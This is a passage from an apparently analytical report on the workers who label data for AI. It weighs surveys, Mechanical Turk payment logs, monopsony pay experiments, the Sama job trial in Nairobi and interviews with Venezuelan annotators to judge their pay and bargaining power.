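| Venezuela | 2020–22 | 283 | The platforms Microworkers and Clickworker |
| Brazil | 2023 | 477 | Microworkers |
| Madagascar | 2021–22 | 296 | Local firms that take contracts from abroad |
| France | From 2018 | 909 | One Paris platform, open only to French residents |
| Egypt | May–September 2024 | 639 complete, 308 partial | Tasks posted on Microworkers and Clickworker |
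| Latin America | May–August 2025 | 30 | Online annotator groups, whose members passed the survey on |
| Kenya | December 2025 | 134 | A workers' collective's messaging channel |
| 100 countries | February 2024–January 2025 | 776 | Mostly the platforms themselves |

Everyone in the table volunteered, so the size of a sample is a poor guide to its accuracy. With a random sample of *n* people, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about

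$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

which is 4 points for the Egyptian survey, 8 for the Kenyan one and 18 for the Latin American one. But this formula covers only the luck of the draw. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, a bigger sample will reproduce the same mistake more precisely.

The likely direction of a survey's bias depends on how researchers found people. A questionnaire posted as a task on Microworkers reaches those who are logged in and looking for tasks that week. It overrepresents heavy users and misses people who found a better job, gave up or lost their accounts. A workers' collective probably attracts people with experience and grievances, and most of the Kenyan respondents had done the work for at least four years. A firm's own staff may be careful about what they write. When Fairwork (2025) assessed the vendor Appen in the Philippines, Appen facilitated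 the worker survey. In its global survey, Fairwork reduced this problem on one platform by collecting more answers than it used, so that managers who had sent out invitations couldn't tell whose answers counted. Fairwork also states that the global survey is not meant to be representative.

The Latin American survey is too weak to support any percentage. Mushro writes that 68.8% of respondents were women, but no whole number out of 30 respondents gives that figure. With 30 or fewer people, only 11 out of 16 does, so perhaps only 16 people answered that question. The Kenyan questionnaire took five minutes and left terms undefined. Fifty-one of its 134 respondents reported working directly for OpenAI at some point, but many of them may have meant that OpenAI was their employer's client, since it bought labelling in Kenya through Sama.

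### Young, often educated, and not always men

Most respondents were young. About 70% of the Venezuelans and nine in ten of the Malagasy workers were under 35, and 74% of the Egyptians were between 18 and 34. French data workers were older, mostly between 25 and 44.

They also had more education than one would expect from the tasks. Over half of the Venezuelans had a university degree, often in engineering or computing, and so did three quarters of the Malagasy workers and 70% of the Egyptians. In France, two in five had one. One participant in an Egyptian focus group wondered whether to leave an engineering degree off their profile, because some workers think degrees reduce their chances of getting tasks.

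In the World Bank's random web survey, by contrast, only about 15% of people whose main online gig was microtasks had a university degree. Part of the gap may come from the Bank's category, which includes anyone who answers surveys for small payments. Recruitment probably matters too, since the Egyptian questionnaire had 133 questions and took half an hour, which may have put off people who found reading or writing harder. It is therefore fair to call regular users of Microworkers and Clickworker well educated, but not everyone who has been paid to tag pictures.

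Men made up two thirds of the Venezuelan respondents and 76% of the Egyptian ones, while women made up almost two thirds in Brazil and a majority in France. Casilli and colleagues argue that where annotation is among the better incomes available, as in Venezuela, young men with technical degrees compete for it full time. In richer countries, they argue, it supplements other income, and women with children and part-time jobs do more of it. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit Egypt well. Nearly half of the Egyptian respondents had another job and most spent only a couple of hours a day on platforms, yet three quarters were men. *Data Work in Egypt* suggests that women face barriers that have little to do with the role of the income, such as worries about safety online.

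In the Egyptian sample, 21% of women and 10% of men had no other job, and more women than men checked for new tasks several times a day. Women still earned slightly less. In Kenya, women reported shorter hours, less experience and lower pay than men. Wilson and colleagues did not separate the effects of hours and experience on pay, so women's lower pay there may simply reflect fewer hours.

### Why people take up the work

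The best support for the entry test comes from Venezuela. Large numbers of Venezuelans joined international platforms from about 2017, as the economy collapsed. Platforms were the main source of income for three quarters of those surveyed, and they spent the money mostly on necessities. They started when their wages stopped covering food and treated the work as a job, sometimes getting up before dawn to be online during clients' office hours.

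The Malagasy workers resemble the hypothetical Kenyan graduate who had never held a salaried job. For many of the men, data work was a first step into formal employment after university. They had better wages and social protection than people in the informal economy. They saw the job as temporary and hoped to find work that used their degrees, but few such jobs were available.

The Brazilians depended less on platforms than the Venezuelans did, but their family incomes were about 30% below the national average. About a third relied on data work alone, and some 40% were unemployed, inactive or in informal jobs. In France, over two thirds used platforms to supplement another income, usually a salary. Some of them may well be like Wood's French peasants, who used the market without depending on it. But more than one in five lived below the poverty line, and women in salaried jobs worked part-time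 more often than men.

The Egyptian results are harder to interpret. Financial necessity was the main motivation for 83% of respondents, three quarters said they needed platforms to pay their bills, and few spent the money on hobbies or holidays. Yet nearly half had another job, almost two thirds of those jobs were full-time, and respondents averaged 12.3 hours a week on platforms. These answers are consistent if ordinary jobs pay too little. Nearly half of the households had less than 8,000 Egyptian pounds a month (about $169) from all sources. Average platform earnings were 2,793 pounds a month, which would be about 35% of the income of a household at that limit.

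The World Bank's survey gives less support to the claim that most gig workers have no alternative. About 35% of both men and women chose extra income or higher pay as their main reason for doing online gig work, and about a quarter chose flexibility. Only 11 to 14% said they had no other job opportunity. However, the respondents included translators and programmers as well as annotators, and "extra income" can mean money for a holiday or for the electricity bill. The DiPLab question has the opposite weakness, since most people with a job would say they do it because they need the money.

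On balance, the entry test supports Smart and colleagues if they mean that annotators need the income. Only the Venezuelan evidence comes close to showing that earlier livelihoods had failed. None of the surveys followed people over time, and a survey of current workers cannot show whether people leave when something better comes along, because it misses those who left.

### What an hour really pays

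Annotators usually see a rate before they start, but they spend a lot of time on things that no one pays for, such as searching for tasks, reading instructions and taking qualification tests. Suppose a platform posts $6 an hour. An annotator sits at her computer for eight hours and gets five hours of paid tasks. The requester rejects 10% of her work, and she loses 5% of what remains in transfer and conversion fees. Her effective hourly wage is

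$$\frac{5 \times \$6 \times 0.9 \times 0.95}{8} \approx \$3.21.$$

Unpaid time reduces the annotator's hourly earnings the most. The three hours without tasks bring them down from $6 to $3.75, rejections take off about another 37 cents, and fees about 17 cents. With eight full hours of tasks and the same rejections and fees, she would earn $5.13 an hour. A platform could therefore raise her income more by keeping her supplied with tasks than by abolishing fees.

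Fees can be a serious problem for people with small earnings. One Egyptian paid 120 pounds, over 4% of average monthly earnings, for a card to receive the money. The vendor Clickworker held payments for tasks on Microsoft's platform for 39 days, and the money then had to pass through PayPal before reaching the card. Another 120 respondents used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get their money into Egypt.

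Surveys can measure effective wages only if respondents remember their earnings and count their unpaid hours. *Data Work in Egypt* reports average pay of $1.22 an hour. Its average monthly earnings of $58.76 for 12.3 hours a week come to about $1.10 an hour, so the $1.22 figure probably covers all time on the platforms, not just paid minutes. Incomes varied widely, with almost half of those who answered earning less than $30 in the previous month and about 4% earning more than $300.

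In Kenya the most common monthly pay was $200 to $300, and about half of respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. Someone in the middle of both ranges would earn about $1.15 an hour, close to the Egyptian figure, although most Egyptian workers worked far fewer hours. In Madagascar, about half of an employee's pay was a bonus tied to performance, so the hourly wage is hard to state in advance. Casilli also told Democracy Now! that a company there paid people in rice, sugar and beans.

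The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has the best-known global figures. According to Casilli and colleagues, its 2021 report on digital platforms found average earnings of $3.30 an hour for data workers and $7.60 for online freelancers. *Data Work in Egypt* compares its own figure of $1.22 with a 2018 ILO average of $4.43, which it describes in one place as covering workers in 75 countries and in another as covering only developing countries. The comparison therefore can't show whether pay in Egypt has fallen.

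### Comparing wages between countries

An Egyptian worker earning $1.22 an hour could be badly paid or slightly better paid than her neighbours, depending on the measure. At market exchange rates, she earns 17% of the US federal minimum wage. That comparison is right for calculating what a requester saves by sending work to Cairo, but it understates what she can buy, because a dollar buys more in Egypt. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity, which converts money at the rate that would buy the same basket of goods in both countries. If, for illustration, Egyptian prices were a quarter of American prices, $1.22 would buy what $4.88 buys in the United States.

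| Benchmark | Hourly rate | $1.22 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal minimum wage, market exchange rate | $7.25 | 17% |
| The same wage, if Egyptian prices are a quarter of American ones | $1.81 | 67% |
| Average pay in Egypt | $1.01 | 121% |
| Egyptian minimum wage, spread over a 45-hour week | $0.75 | 162% |

Adjusting for purchasing power slightly overstates what annotators' pay is worth, because they need things that cost much the same everywhere, like a laptop. Local wages are a better measure of whether someone gains by taking the work, since they are close to what that person could earn elsewhere. Compared with local wages, the average Egyptian respondent earned quite well per hour.

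The Egyptian survey judges pay more harshly because it compares monthly incomes. Average platform earnings were $58.76 a month, well under half of the minimum wage, which it puts at $147. But the minimum wage is for a full-time job, and most respondents worked on platforms for about 12 hours a week. At 45 hours a week, $1.22 an hour would bring in about $238 a month, more than the $195 the survey gives as the average Egyptian salary. The monthly comparison would be fair only if people wanted more hours and could not get them. This was probably true of many respondents, since tasks run out and the largest group had earnings that fluctuated sharply over three months, but the survey does not measure how many extra hours they wanted.

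Kenyan annotators look worse off by a local standard. Wilson and colleagues compare the common pay band of $200 to $300 a month with a national average of $540, and most of their respondents worked roughly full time. But that average may be too high a benchmark. If it covers mainly formal employees, it leaves out the many Kenyans who sell goods on the street or do casual work, which may be the realistic alternative for a young graduate without contacts.

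Venezuela's minimum wage is useless as a benchmark for pay. Mushro gives it as $2.40 an hour, but Venezuelan law sets it by the month. It had been 130 bolívares a month since 2022, worth about a dollar by August 2025. Government bonuses add to it, but a platform could promise to pay the legal minimum and still offer almost nothing.

A living wage avoids this problem by starting from what a household needs to buy, but it also depends on assumptions. Suppose a family in Cairo needs $400 a month. If one person earns all of it by working 195 hours, the living wage is $2.05 an hour, and a wage of $1.22 falls far short. If two people each work those hours, the living wage is $1.03, and $1.22 is enough. A quoted living wage is therefore incomplete without the number of earners assumed.

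### Does pay follow the place?

Low wages are expected in poor countries, so they cannot decide the pay test on their own. The most relevant survey evidence comes from Fairwork, which, according to Silva, found that crowdworkers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in rich ones even when they worked for the same client, did the same tasks and performed as well or better. This rules out the explanation that poorer countries get easier tasks.

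Fairwork's finding covers working conditions in general, not just pay, and comes from volunteers. Fairwork recruited up to 70 workers on each global platform and spread them fairly evenly across the continents, so a comparison within one platform and one type of task might involve only a few people. The 2021 ILO report has a similar finding for better-paid online work. Freelancers in developing countries earned about 60% less than those in developed countries, even after the researchers controlled for basic characteristics and type of task.

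Workers and vendors also directly describe pay that varies by location. An Egyptian in a focus group said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas, which may be an extreme case. Mushro, who presumably sees the industry's prices through Sapien AI, writes that recordings of European Spanish can pay more than three times as much as Latin American ones. This is weaker evidence, because a client who wants a voice assistant for Madrid has a reason to pay extra for a Madrid accent. Pay for drawing a bounding box around a parked car is a much better test, since the box is worth the same to the client wherever the annotator lives.

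Pay within a country depends partly on what people do. Kenyan workers with more experience and longer hours earned more, but those who saw graphic material every day earned no more than those who never did, even when Wilson and colleagues compared people with similar hours and experience. In a competitive market, employers would normally have to pay extra for unpleasant work, as they do for night shifts. The lack of extra pay suggests that workers have few other job options, but the survey covered only 134 people, and dividing them by hours, experience and exposure leaves some very small groups.

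Fairwork's scores indicate that the platforms promise workers little. Fairwork gives a platform up to ten points, awarding each only if its researchers find evidence that the platform meets a standard, so a low score can also mean that the company didn't cooperate. Appen received 3 points, Remotasks 2, Clickworker 1, and Microworkers and Mechanical Turk none. Only four of the 16 platforms earned the point for paying at least the local minimum wage, and none of the four was primarily an annotation platform. Appen told SOMO that it has since introduced rates that guarantee the equivalent of the local minimum. Scale AI called Fairwork's method "overly subjective" and said that its safeguards already ensure workers earn that much.

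If vendors do set their pay floors by local minimum wages, their policy is to pay by location. A worker in a country with a low minimum wage would earn less than one in a country with a high minimum wage for drawing the same bounding box equally well. This is normal for multinational employers, and it supports the part of the pay test that concerns location. It does not show that buyers can push wages below what the work is worth to them. To show that, researchers need records of who did which task, how well, and for how much.

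## Payment records and experiments on bargaining power

The most detailed records of who did which task, and for how much, come from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The platform listed the price of a task but not how long it would take, so some workers installed a browser plugin that timed their tasks and calculated their hourly pay. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) analysed the plugin's logs of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. Amazon has since closed the marketplace, so the logs don't show current wages, but they are more direct evidence of past pay than workers' recollections.

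### Hourly pay on Mechanical Turk

Workers often accepted several tasks at once so that nobody else could take them. Calculating hourly wages from the time between accepting and submitting each task therefore counts some minutes more than once. Hara and colleagues tried two other methods. One merges overlapping tasks into a single stretch of work. The other also counts gaps of less than a minute between tasks, when the worker was probably looking for the next one.

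| What counts as working time | Median worker, per hour | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each task, from accepting to submitting | $1.77 | $3.13 |
| The same, with overlapping tasks merged | $2.11 | $3.48 |
| Overlapping tasks merged, plus gaps under a minute | $1.99 | $3.32 |

All three methods give a median of about $2 an hour. Only about 4% of workers averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

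Workers returned about 13% of tasks, which means they accepted them but gave up without submitting anything. This unpaid work took 45,778 of the 143,981 logged hours, almost a third, and the short gaps between tasks added about 4,600 hours. Rejections mattered much less than surveys and interviews might suggest. Hara and colleagues knew the outcome of about 30% of the tasks, and requesters had rejected only 0.6% of those. One likely reason is that workers protected their approval rates by returning tasks they thought might be rejected, since many requesters admitted only workers with a high rate.

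The figure for returned tasks is probably too high. The median returned task lasted 28 seconds, but the mean was over six minutes, so a few very long ones make up most of the hours. Some of those were presumably left open in forgotten browser tabs, and Hara and colleagues removed extreme durations only from submitted tasks. The logs also undercount working time because they ignore gaps longer than a minute, so an hour spent refreshing an empty task list isn't counted as work.

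The first error can't change the result much. The average worker earned $95.96 in 54 hours, or $1.78 an hour. Leaving out every hour on returned tasks would raise this to about $2.61, still far below the minimum wage. The sample is a bigger worry, since workers chose to install the plugin and the typical user logged only about six hours with it. Hara and colleagues suspect that the most experienced workers didn't need it. If so, the logs understate what experienced workers could earn.

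The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but the median wage was $2 because much of the work posted in bulk paid badly. The typical requester posted six tasks, while one posted 405,709, more than a tenth of the total. Transcribing data paid a median of $1.24 an hour, and evaluating videos paid $10.30. That gap should shrink if workers can easily find and switch to better tasks, but they had trouble doing so, partly because the platform did not let them sort tasks by hourly pay.

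The logs cannot be used to compare the pay of an Indian and an American who did the same task equally well, because the plugin did not record where workers lived or how accurate their work was. The closest available comparison is between tasks restricted to workers in certain places, which paid a median of $3.10 an hour, and tasks with no requirements, which paid a median of $2.45. That difference could easily come from the kind of task. Experience did not explain high earnings either. Half of the 111 people who earned more than the minimum wage had done a dozen tasks or fewer, and some of them probably got lucky with a single task.

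### An hourly wage for Venezuelans

Between March 2020 and April 2021, Scale AI ran a programme called Remotasks Plus, which offered Venezuelans a minimum hourly wage, training and bonuses in place of pure piecework. Posada, Quijano and Tubaro's *How do platforms pay data workers* draws on a dataset from Remotasks that covers every participant's hours, quality, bonuses and payments, and on interviews with former participants.

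The programme's workforce grew steadily through 2020, and for many participants the work went from a side activity to their main source of income. A few contributors did most of the work, while the majority put in limited hours. Posada and colleagues found that Remotasks had unclear criteria for awarding bonuses, imposing sanctions and adding hours. Later work on the same records found that pay depended more on time than on quality and that bonuses were only weakly related to performance, although the quality scores were also unreliable.

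Participation fell noticeably in 2021, which Posada and colleagues partly attribute to worsening conditions. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), Scale stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week a few months after launching the programme. Someone who worked 70 hours lost the hourly pay for ten of those hours. Scale cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April, telling workers that it had been an experiment.

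Many participants complained that Remotasks undercounted their hours. Payment records can't settle this, because they contain only the hours that Remotasks credited. Matt Park, a Scale executive, replied that the company's records showed no outstanding payments from the programme, but those records have the same limitation.

This is fairly good evidence for the control test. Scale alone changed the hours and bonuses and finally ended the programme, and participants could accept each change or leave. Some left when the terms got worse, so they were not completely stuck, but they had few other buyers for their work. When Uber bought the company behind Spare5, a rival platform, in 2019 and restricted access to it, Spare5's annotators moved to Remotasks in large numbers. By the middle of 2018, around 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with Spare5 and another platform, Hive Micro, and a company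 with that many potential recruits has little reason to worry about losing one worker.

Every participant was in Venezuela, so the records cannot show whether Scale paid less there than elsewhere for the same work. Appen did pay by location, as the pay test predicts. Wilson Pang, then its chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that the company adjusted its pay per task to the minimum wage where each worker lived.

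### Monopsony power

The pay test also requires evidence of monopsony power, which is a buyer's ability to hold wages below what the work is worth to that buyer. The word originally described a market with a single buyer, such as a town where the mine is the only employer. A buyer among thousands can also have this power if its workers don't leave when it pays less.

The usual measure is the elasticity of labour supply, *e*, which is the percentage change in the number of people willing to work for a requester when it changes its pay by 1%. If a requester cuts pay by 10% and loses 1% of its workers, *e* is 0.1. If it loses all of them, *e* is at least 10.

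Suppose an hour of annotation is worth *v* to the requester, which pays a wage *w* and keeps the difference, *v* − *w*. Raising pay by 1% brings in *e*% more hours, each of which earns the requester *v* − *w*. It also adds 1% of *w* to the cost of every hour the requester was already buying. The most profitable wage is the one where the gain equals the cost:

$$e\,(v - w) = w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = v\,\frac{e}{1+e}$$

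For an hour worth $10, this gives the following wages.

| *e* | Wage as a share of value | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 9% | $0.91 |
| 1 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 10 | about 91% | $9.09 |

Researchers can measure *e* by changing the pay and counting how many workers accept, whereas the worker's bargaining power was an assumption in the bargaining equation used earlier.

### How Dube and colleagues measured it

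Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2018), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated *e* for Mechanical Turk in two ways. First, they used about 645,000 batches of tasks that web scrapers had collected between 2014 and 2017 to see how long each batch stayed open. If workers respond strongly to pay, well-paid batches should disappear quickly. In the raw data, well-paid batches stayed open slightly longer, probably because requesters pay more for tasks that people dislike, which would hide any effect of pay.

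To deal with this, Dube and colleagues trained a model to predict a batch's pay and duration from everything visible in the posting, including its title, description, size and entry requirements. They then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. These batches filled only slightly faster. The estimate of *e* was 0.08, so paying 10% more shortened the wait by less than 1%.

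This method fails if an unmeasured factor affects both pay and speed. Dube and colleagues therefore reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had randomised pay, mostly for other purposes.

Two of the experiments measured whether workers would stay. In the first, John Horton and colleagues offered people who had finished a small task more of the same work at a random price between 10 and 25 cents. The task was to transcribe Tagalog translations of paragraphs by Adam Smith, and *e* was about 0.23. In the second, more than 5,000 participants tagged pages of the 1850 US census, and *e* was about 0.05.

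The other three experiments measured whether higher pay attracts workers, which is harder because workers who can see the same task at two prices will take the better one. To avoid this, the researchers used a "honeypot", a short survey posted at a fixed price that asked workers whether they would like to hear about future work. They randomly divided those who said yes into groups and used an obscure feature of the platform to show each group the next task at only one price, in what looked like an ordinary listing.

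In one honeypot, the task was to decide whether an Amazon product review was positive or negative. Three groups of 600 were offered it at 3, 4 or 5 cents, and 357, 351 and 371 people accepted, respectively. Paying 5 cents instead of 3 brought in only 14 more people. The estimate of *e* from this experiment is 0.07, with a margin of error that includes zero. The estimate from all three honeypots together is 0.06, which is distinguishable from zero, and the weighted average of all five experiments is 0.14.

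Dube and colleagues conclude that workers earned less than 20% of what they produced, using a version of the formula that combines how pay affects attracting and keeping workers. This is the most useful estimate available for this part of the pay test, but it assumes that requesters fully used their power, and many clearly did not. Under that assumption, if *e* is 0.1, the average requester in the logs, who paid $11.58 an hour, received $127 of value from each hour of work, which is hard to believe. A wage of $2 implies a value of $22, which is much more plausible for a business that would otherwise hire an American clerk. The estimate probably fits the bulk requesters best, and they provided most of the work.

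The simple formula applies to a requester in a hurry, as the *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) explains. If a task can stay on the site for weeks, a refusal matters little to the requester because somebody else may accept tomorrow, so the most profitable wage is even lower than the formula gives.

### A low elasticity does not prove that workers are trapped

*e* measures how many people turn down one requester's task when it pays less. We can't infer from it why the others accept, and desperation is only one possible reason.

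The payments in these experiments were tiny. Few people will spend time comparing a 3-cent task with a 5-cent one, even if they have excellent alternatives. In one honeypot, the researchers asked people to think of uses for a brick. Of the 131 people offered nothing, 68 (52%) did it anyway, and an offer of 25 cents raised the share who accepted to 69%. Those who did it for free might have been bored, curious or helpful, but they were not doing it because they needed the money.

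This can't be the whole explanation, because Dube and colleagues found that people who worked on the platform for more than ten hours and mainly for money had elasticities about as low as everyone else's, at 0.19 and 0.12 in the two experiments on staying. For them, the better explanation is probably that they couldn't tell which tasks were worth doing, since it was hard to judge how long a task would take, how dull it would be or whether the requester would approve it. Workers' tastes also differ, so a requester who pays a little less keeps those who enjoy its work.

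None of these explanations depends on workers being poor. One of the scrapers logged in with a US address, so it collected tasks open to Americans, who can hardly all have been dispossessed. Buyers can have a lot of power over workers because of how a marketplace presents the work, which weakens the case that this power comes from dispossession. A Venezuelan with no savings may well be less able to refuse a task than an American, but the Mechanical Turk experiments don't measure that difference.

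Buyers don't have this much power on every platform. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) estimated that an hour of online gig work created about $4.24 of surplus, the gain to both sides combined, and that about 46% of it went to workers. This isn't directly comparable to the 20% figure, which is a share of the whole value of the work, not of the gain. Still, 46% is far from the lopsided deals on Mechanical Turk. Workers benefit when clients care who does the job, but annotators who draw boxes around cars are easy to swap for one another.

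An experiment in India gives a clearer example of workers responding little to pay for reasons that have little to do with the buyer. Suhani Jalota and Lisa Ho offered jobs to 3,200 married women in Mumbai who were not working or looking for work. They randomly chose whether each job was at home or at an office and which of three wages it paid. The jobs took two hours a day, six days a week, and paid up to $60, $150 or $300 a month, according to an article on the World Bank's research blog. That is roughly $1.15, $2.90 or $5.80 an hour. The highest wage exceeded the average household income of $250.

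When the job was at home, 56% of the women started it, compared with 27% when it was in an office, even though the office was for women only, allowed children and was within a five-minute walk. Wages high enough to double the household's income raised take-up by only 8 percentage points. If that means an increase from about 38% to 46% for five times the pay, *e* is about 0.12, almost the same as on Mechanical Turk. But the Mumbai women were clearly able to refuse the job, since more than half of them did. The main constraint seems to have been what a married woman could do outside the home. Ho reports that in a parallel experiment, their husbands responded more strongly to pay.

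Karya, an Indian vendor of data work, describes jobs like these as digital microwork. Its smartphone platform also supplied the tasks for an earlier trial in West Bengal, described by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. In that trial, 69% of the women had never worked for pay and only 36% had the final say over whether they took a paid job. *Bringing Work Home* (Ho, Karandikar and Jalota, 2023) found that nearly half of the women outside the labour force took the most flexible job. These women are an awkward case for the entry test. They had not lost a livelihood, and many took the work because it was the first paid job that fitted around their housework. An employer who understands this could pay them very little, and they might still be pleased to have the work.

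### The Nairobi trial

The best evidence on whether annotation jobs make people better off comes from a randomised trial that MIT economists ran with Sama between 2017 and 2020. Sama writes on its website that it wanted an outside check on its impact. The trial, reported in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021), followed 1,115 applicants to a free ten-day course in digital work. Applicants had to be between 18 and 35, speak English and have finished high school, and about 60% were unemployed at the start.

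The economists randomly assigned the applicants to three groups. The control group got nothing, the second got the course, and the third got the course and a referral for a job at Sama's centre, where staff tagged and annotated images for clients such as Google and Walmart. The referral did not guarantee a job, and only about half of the third group ever worked there. The table gives the results about two and a half years later, with the control group's level first, followed by the other groups' differences from it.

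| | Control group | Course only | Course and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 281 | 286 | 548 |
| Monthly earnings, Kenyan shillings | 13,440 | +2,033 | +4,973 |
| Unemployed | 30% | −1 point | −10 points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 | +6.0 |
| Women's monthly earnings | 10,214 | −100 | +6,146 |
| Men's monthly earnings | 17,219 | +3,753 | +4,398 |

The referral raised earnings by 37%, or roughly $50 a month, with gains of 60% for women and 26% for men. The course alone had no reliable effect on any of these outcomes, and a year earlier its graduates had been earning slightly less than the control group by one measure. Atkin and colleagues think the course had raised their hopes of a technical job and they were holding out for one. The men eventually settled for other work, while the women in this group still showed no gain at the end. Graduates could use the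 skills at Sama but had trouble getting paid for them elsewhere.

Because the table shows averages for everyone with a referral, including those whom Sama never hired, the effect on people who got the job must be about twice as large. Most of the gain in earnings came from having more work. Hours rose by 22% and earnings by 37%, so average earnings per hour rose by only about 12%.

The results have some weaknesses. Participants reported their own earnings by phone. About 85% of the control and referral groups answered the final survey, but in the earlier survey the referral group's response rate was about 29 points below the control group's. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced its Covid restrictions, when Sama's staff could work from home and many other people lost income. Among those interviewed before the restrictions, the gain from a referral was 27%,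 which in this smaller sample was no longer clearly different from the gain from the course alone. The trial also predates Sama's work on toxic text for OpenAI and the lawsuits over its Facebook moderation, so it doesn't measure the psychological harm from that work.

Even so, a gain of a quarter or more is large for a job referral, and it supports the objection that annotation benefits the people who do it. The results also count against part of Smart and colleagues' argument, that annotation maintains market dependence by keeping workers financially insecure. If it did, people with referrals should have been no better able to cope without their next pay packet. Instead they relied less on money from relatives and the government, and were about 10 points more likely to have a bank account and 11 points more likely to have savings, though the evidence on how much they had saved is weaker.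 Their life satisfaction was also about half a point higher on a ten-point scale.

### A gain and a small share

The Nairobi trial compares a job at Sama with whatever else the applicants would have done, but it has no data on what Google or Walmart paid for the work. Entry-level staff cost Sama an average of $301 a month in salary and benefits for about 22 nine-hour shifts, or $1.52 an hour. The trial would have found the same 37% gain whether the client paid $3 or $15 for that hour. The Mechanical Turk experiments give evidence on how the value of the work is split, but they don't show what workers would have earned without the platform.

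The two findings are consistent because, as in the earlier bargaining example, a worker can be better off than in her next best job while the buyers keep most of the gain.

Monopsony also makes it possible to raise wages without the job losses that Young conceded might follow. In a competitive market, some workers would lose their jobs, because a requester that already pays $9.09 for an hour of work worth $10 can't afford much more. But if a requester pays only $0.91 for that hour and a rule raises the wage to $3, the requester still earns $7, and the higher wage attracts a few more workers. Dube and colleagues think their results may justify the minimum rates that some research funders have set for crowdwork. For workers to keep their jobs, though, the rule would have to apply wherever the requester could send the work, and the $3 would have to be less than the price of having an AI model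 do it.

For the control test, there is strong evidence that buyers set the terms. Mechanical Turk requesters posted a price and workers accepted or declined it, and Scale rewrote the rules of Remotasks Plus as it went along. The evidence that annotators cannot leave is much weaker. Participation in Remotasks Plus fell as the terms got worse. The average entry-level worker stayed at Sama for 25 months, which could mean that the job was good or that workers had no alternative. Former Sama staff in the trial earned more than the control group even after they left, which suggests that some found better jobs, although the people Sama chose to hire might have done well anyway. A honeypot experiment among annotators in Kenya or Venezuela, with sums large enough to matter to them, would be a much better test.

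## Interviews with people who annotate from home

The best evidence on why Venezuelan annotators put up with low pay and sudden rule changes is their own accounts, since nobody has run a pay experiment on them. Between February and August 2021, the Colombian sociologist Julian Posada interviewed 38 people who did data work from home for three platforms. Most were Venezuelans living in Venezuela. His paper, *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, gives the platforms invented names and identifies interviewees only by first name.

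Julián Posada had planned to do fieldwork across Latin America. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, that his colleague Florian Schmidt had noticed heavy, unexplained web traffic from Venezuela to annotation sites. The pandemic then forced Posada to do all his research online, and most of the workers he found were Venezuelan.

### How a currency collapse supplied annotators

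Melba, one of the annotators interviewed, had retired from the state oil company on a pension of 1.8 million bolívares a month. By 2021 that was worth about a dollar, and she said it would not buy half a dozen eggs. Enrique lived with his wife, his mother and his aunt, who each received about seven million bolívares a month. A dollar cost three million by then, so the three incomes came to about $7. *Deeply Embedded Wages* (Posada, 2024) quotes Enrique's estimate that the household needed about $50 a week for food alone.

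Camila, an annotator whom Posada describes in an article for Bot Populi, earned $10 to $20 a week when the minimum wage was around a dollar a month. Her pay was at least 40 times the minimum wage, but it barely covered her family's necessities. Scale AI told MIT Technology Review that Venezuelans on Remotasks averaged only a little over 90 cents an hour, and Posada put the bottom of the range at 50 cents in Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), a broadcast interview.

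Poor people need a computer, an internet connection and some schooling to become annotators. Venezuela had all three because of its oil. In its richer years, Hugo Chávez's government gave schoolchildren and teachers free laptops called Canaimas, which families kept or sold. None of the people Posada interviewed paid directly for electricity, and the state subsidised internet access. Universities had trained engineers for an oil industry that could no longer pay them a living wage. Schmidt told MIT Technology Review that "a mixture of poverty and good infrastructure" made the phenomenon possible.

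At about the same time, in 2017, German carmakers afraid of falling behind Tesla and Uber began ordering huge amounts of precisely labelled video. Schmidt calls the timing "a freak coincidence", and the order of events matters for any claim that the vendors engineered it. Scale AI first recruited in the Philippines and Kenya. Other vendors saw sign-ups from Venezuela jump, and Scale then saw the same on its own platform. It began recruiting aggressively in Venezuela only in 2019, with referral codes and a social media campaign that led people to expect a lot of money.

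Much of the recruiting happened by word of mouth, without a vendor. Juana Torres reports in the Global Labour Column (2024) that 41% of the Venezuelan platform workers in one survey had heard about the work from someone they knew, compared with 18% across Latin America. She also notes that Uber and the delivery company Rappi, which provide work for unemployed people elsewhere in the region, do not operate in Venezuela. A wave of crime also made working at home more attractive.

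The interviews complicate the entry test a little. Olivia, a petroleum engineer who tested oil quality in a state laboratory, first tried annotation platforms as a student in 2016, and they became her main occupation only when she lost the laboratory job in the pandemic. Oskarina Fuentes, whom MIT Technology Review interviewed, also joined the vendor Appen as a student and saved $10 to $15 a week. Then inflation wiped out the value of the oil-industry job she had been offered. Both women entered the market voluntarily and later became dependent on it without changing platform, so a survey that asked only why they had signed up would have missed their dependence.

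A comparison with Argentina shows that inflation alone is not enough to produce this dependence. In *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) gave workers in both countries the same questionnaire.

| | Argentina | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|
| Data work is the main source of income | 31% | 75% |
| Earnings go mostly on necessities | 20% | 68% |
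| Earnings go mostly into savings | 55% | 24% |
| Average monthly earnings from data work | $83 | $70 |
| Average local wage a month, about 2022 | $614 | $138 |

Argentinians were also losing income to inflation and wanted dollars, but their ordinary jobs still paid several times what a platform did, so they kept those jobs and saved the dollars they earned from annotation. In Venezuela, platform earnings were about half the average wage, which makes it sensible to give up a local job for annotation. The Argentine wage figure covers only registered employees, not informal workers, so the gap between the countries is somewhat smaller than it looks.

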